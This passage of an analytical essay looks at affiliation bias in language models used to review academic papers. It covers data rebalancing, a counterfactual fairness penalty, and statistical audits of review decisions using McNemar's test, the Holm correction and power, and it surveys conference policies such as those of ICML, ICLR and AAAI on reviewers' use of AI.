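Rebalancing the training data can leave differences in scores between groups unchanged. Suppose a developer trains a reviewing model on 900 reviews of papers from well-known universities, with an average score of 6, and 100 reviews of papers from little-known ones, with an average of 5. Counting each of the 100 reviews nine times gives the two groups equal influence, but the averages are still 6 and 5, so the model can still learn to give papers from little-known universities lower scores. Adding a copy of each review with the affiliation swapped would remove this link, because each paper would then appear with the same score under both kinds of university.

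Regularisation can target the gap itself. A developer could have the model rate each training paper p under two author lines, m and m′, and add a penalty when the soft ratings differ:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × [rating(p, m) − rating(p, m′)]²

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the two soft ratings are 7.25 and 6.75, the penalty is 0.25 × λ, and it is zero when they are equal. Calculating it doesn't require the paper's correct score. The penalty applies whichever university the model favours, which guards against overcorrection. That is a real danger, because post-training seems to have enlarged some models' preferences in hiring. Dai and colleagues describe similar constraints against source bias, but none of the audits of model reviewers tested one against affiliation bias.

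The penalty would cover only the differences that the developer included in training. A model might learn to ignore university names and still give lower scores to writing that sounds non-native. Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced some gender and racial biases but not prestige bias, because developers never targeted it. If they are right, targeting prestige bias may reduce it, but developers need to test separately for each bias they target.

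An editor could also correct the scores afterwards. If an audit finds that a model scores papers from little-known universities 0.1 points too low, the editor could add 0.1 to each of them. But the gap in the ICLR audit differed greatly between subfields, so a uniform correction would raise some papers' scores too much and others' too little. The editor would also need the authors' affiliations to apply it, and hiding those from the model would be simpler.

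### An audit that a conference could run

A conference can measure the bias that remains after any remedy. Suppose it has a model score 500 papers twice, once with the authors' affiliations and once without, and counts every paper above a fixed score as accepted. The decision stays the same for 438 papers. Showing the affiliations turns 40 rejections into acceptances and 22 acceptances into rejections.

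McNemar's test uses only the 62 decisions that changed. If affiliations made no systematic difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and one would expect about 31 of each. The statistic measures how far the counts depart from that:

(40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324 / 62 ≈ 5.2

Showing affiliations increased acceptances by 18 out of 500 papers, or 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 6.7 points). If affiliations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

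This shows that affiliations affect decisions, but not that the model prefers famous universities, because the 40 papers that gained might come from any institution. The test can also miss a strong preference. If 31 papers from well-known universities moved up and 31 from little-known ones moved down, the statistic would be zero. The two counts would always be equal if the conference accepted a fixed number of papers, because every paper that moved up would push another out. A better design would score each paper once with a well-known university and once with a little-known one, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did, and apply a fixed threshold to both versions. McNemar's test would then compare the two kinds of university directly.

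Randomness in the model's answers can also hide an effect. Suppose it added 50 changes in each direction, making the counts 90 and 72. The difference would still be 18, but the statistic would fall to 2.0 (p ≈ 0.16). The conference could reduce this noise by averaging several scores for each version of a paper.

#### Testing several attributes

A conference would probably want to test more than affiliation, and each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. If it also tested gender, country, seniority and publication record, and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

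The Holm correction, which Howell and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If affiliation had the smallest of the five p-values, its 0.022 would become 0.11, which is no longer significant. Conference organizers who care mainly about affiliation should therefore name affiliation as the main test before seeing any results.

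#### Why a small audit can miss a real bias

Suppose the conference tested only 100 papers and found about the same rates of change, with 8 papers moving up and 4 moving down. The estimated effect would be a rise of 4 percentage points, slightly more than in the larger audit, but the statistic would be only 1.3 (p ≈ 0.25). The organisers might announce that they had found no bias. However, the confidence interval would run from about −3 to +11 points, so the data would be compatible with no effect but also with a very large one.

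If the true rates of change are those in the larger example, an audit of 100 papers would detect the effect only about one time in six. An audit of 500 would detect it about 63% of the time, and reaching 80% would take roughly 750 papers. An organiser who reports a null result should therefore give the confidence interval, so readers can see which effects the audit has ruled out.

### What conference rules require

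Conferences have mostly regulated who may use a model and for what. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had two policies for 2026. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, provided the service didn't train on the papers and limited how long it kept them. Policy B forbade asking a model to judge a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could require Policy A for their papers, and reviewers remained responsible for everything they submitted.

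ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to those papers had agreed to these rules and then broken them.

In 2026, ICLR required people to disclose any use of a language model. QIP, a quantum information conference, also requires disclosure in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*. Reviewers may use AI for assistance, but not as a substitute for their own reading and judgement, and they must check any AI analysis they rely on.

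AAAI tells reviewers not to put submissions into systems that might share them, and lets them use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content. However, AAAI itself used a model to write reviews for AAAI-26. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) made senior committee members responsible for removing harmful content. This check would catch an insulting remark about a university, but not a review that was slightly harsher because of the authors' university.

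Other conferences have given models narrower official tasks. In 2024, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tried using a model to help authors with their submission checklists, according to Biswas and colleagues. In 2025, ICLR had a model comment on reviews, and Howell and colleagues report that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews in response.

These provisions protect confidentiality and keep people responsible for reviews, but none requires testing whether a model treats authors equally. ICML forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement, which limits the most direct way a model's bias could affect a score. Policy B still lets a model suggest related work, and a bias towards famous papers in those suggestions could affect what the reviewer thinks is missing.

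ICML's rules let the organisers assign some reviewers to Policy A or Policy B at random, compare the scores and compensate for any systematic difference. This would show whether reviewers under Policy B, who may use models, give higher scores on average. The organisers could use the same data to compare the scores of papers from well-known and little-known universities under each policy. If the gap between them were larger under Policy B, allowing models would have widened it, even though the reviewers never saw the authors' names.
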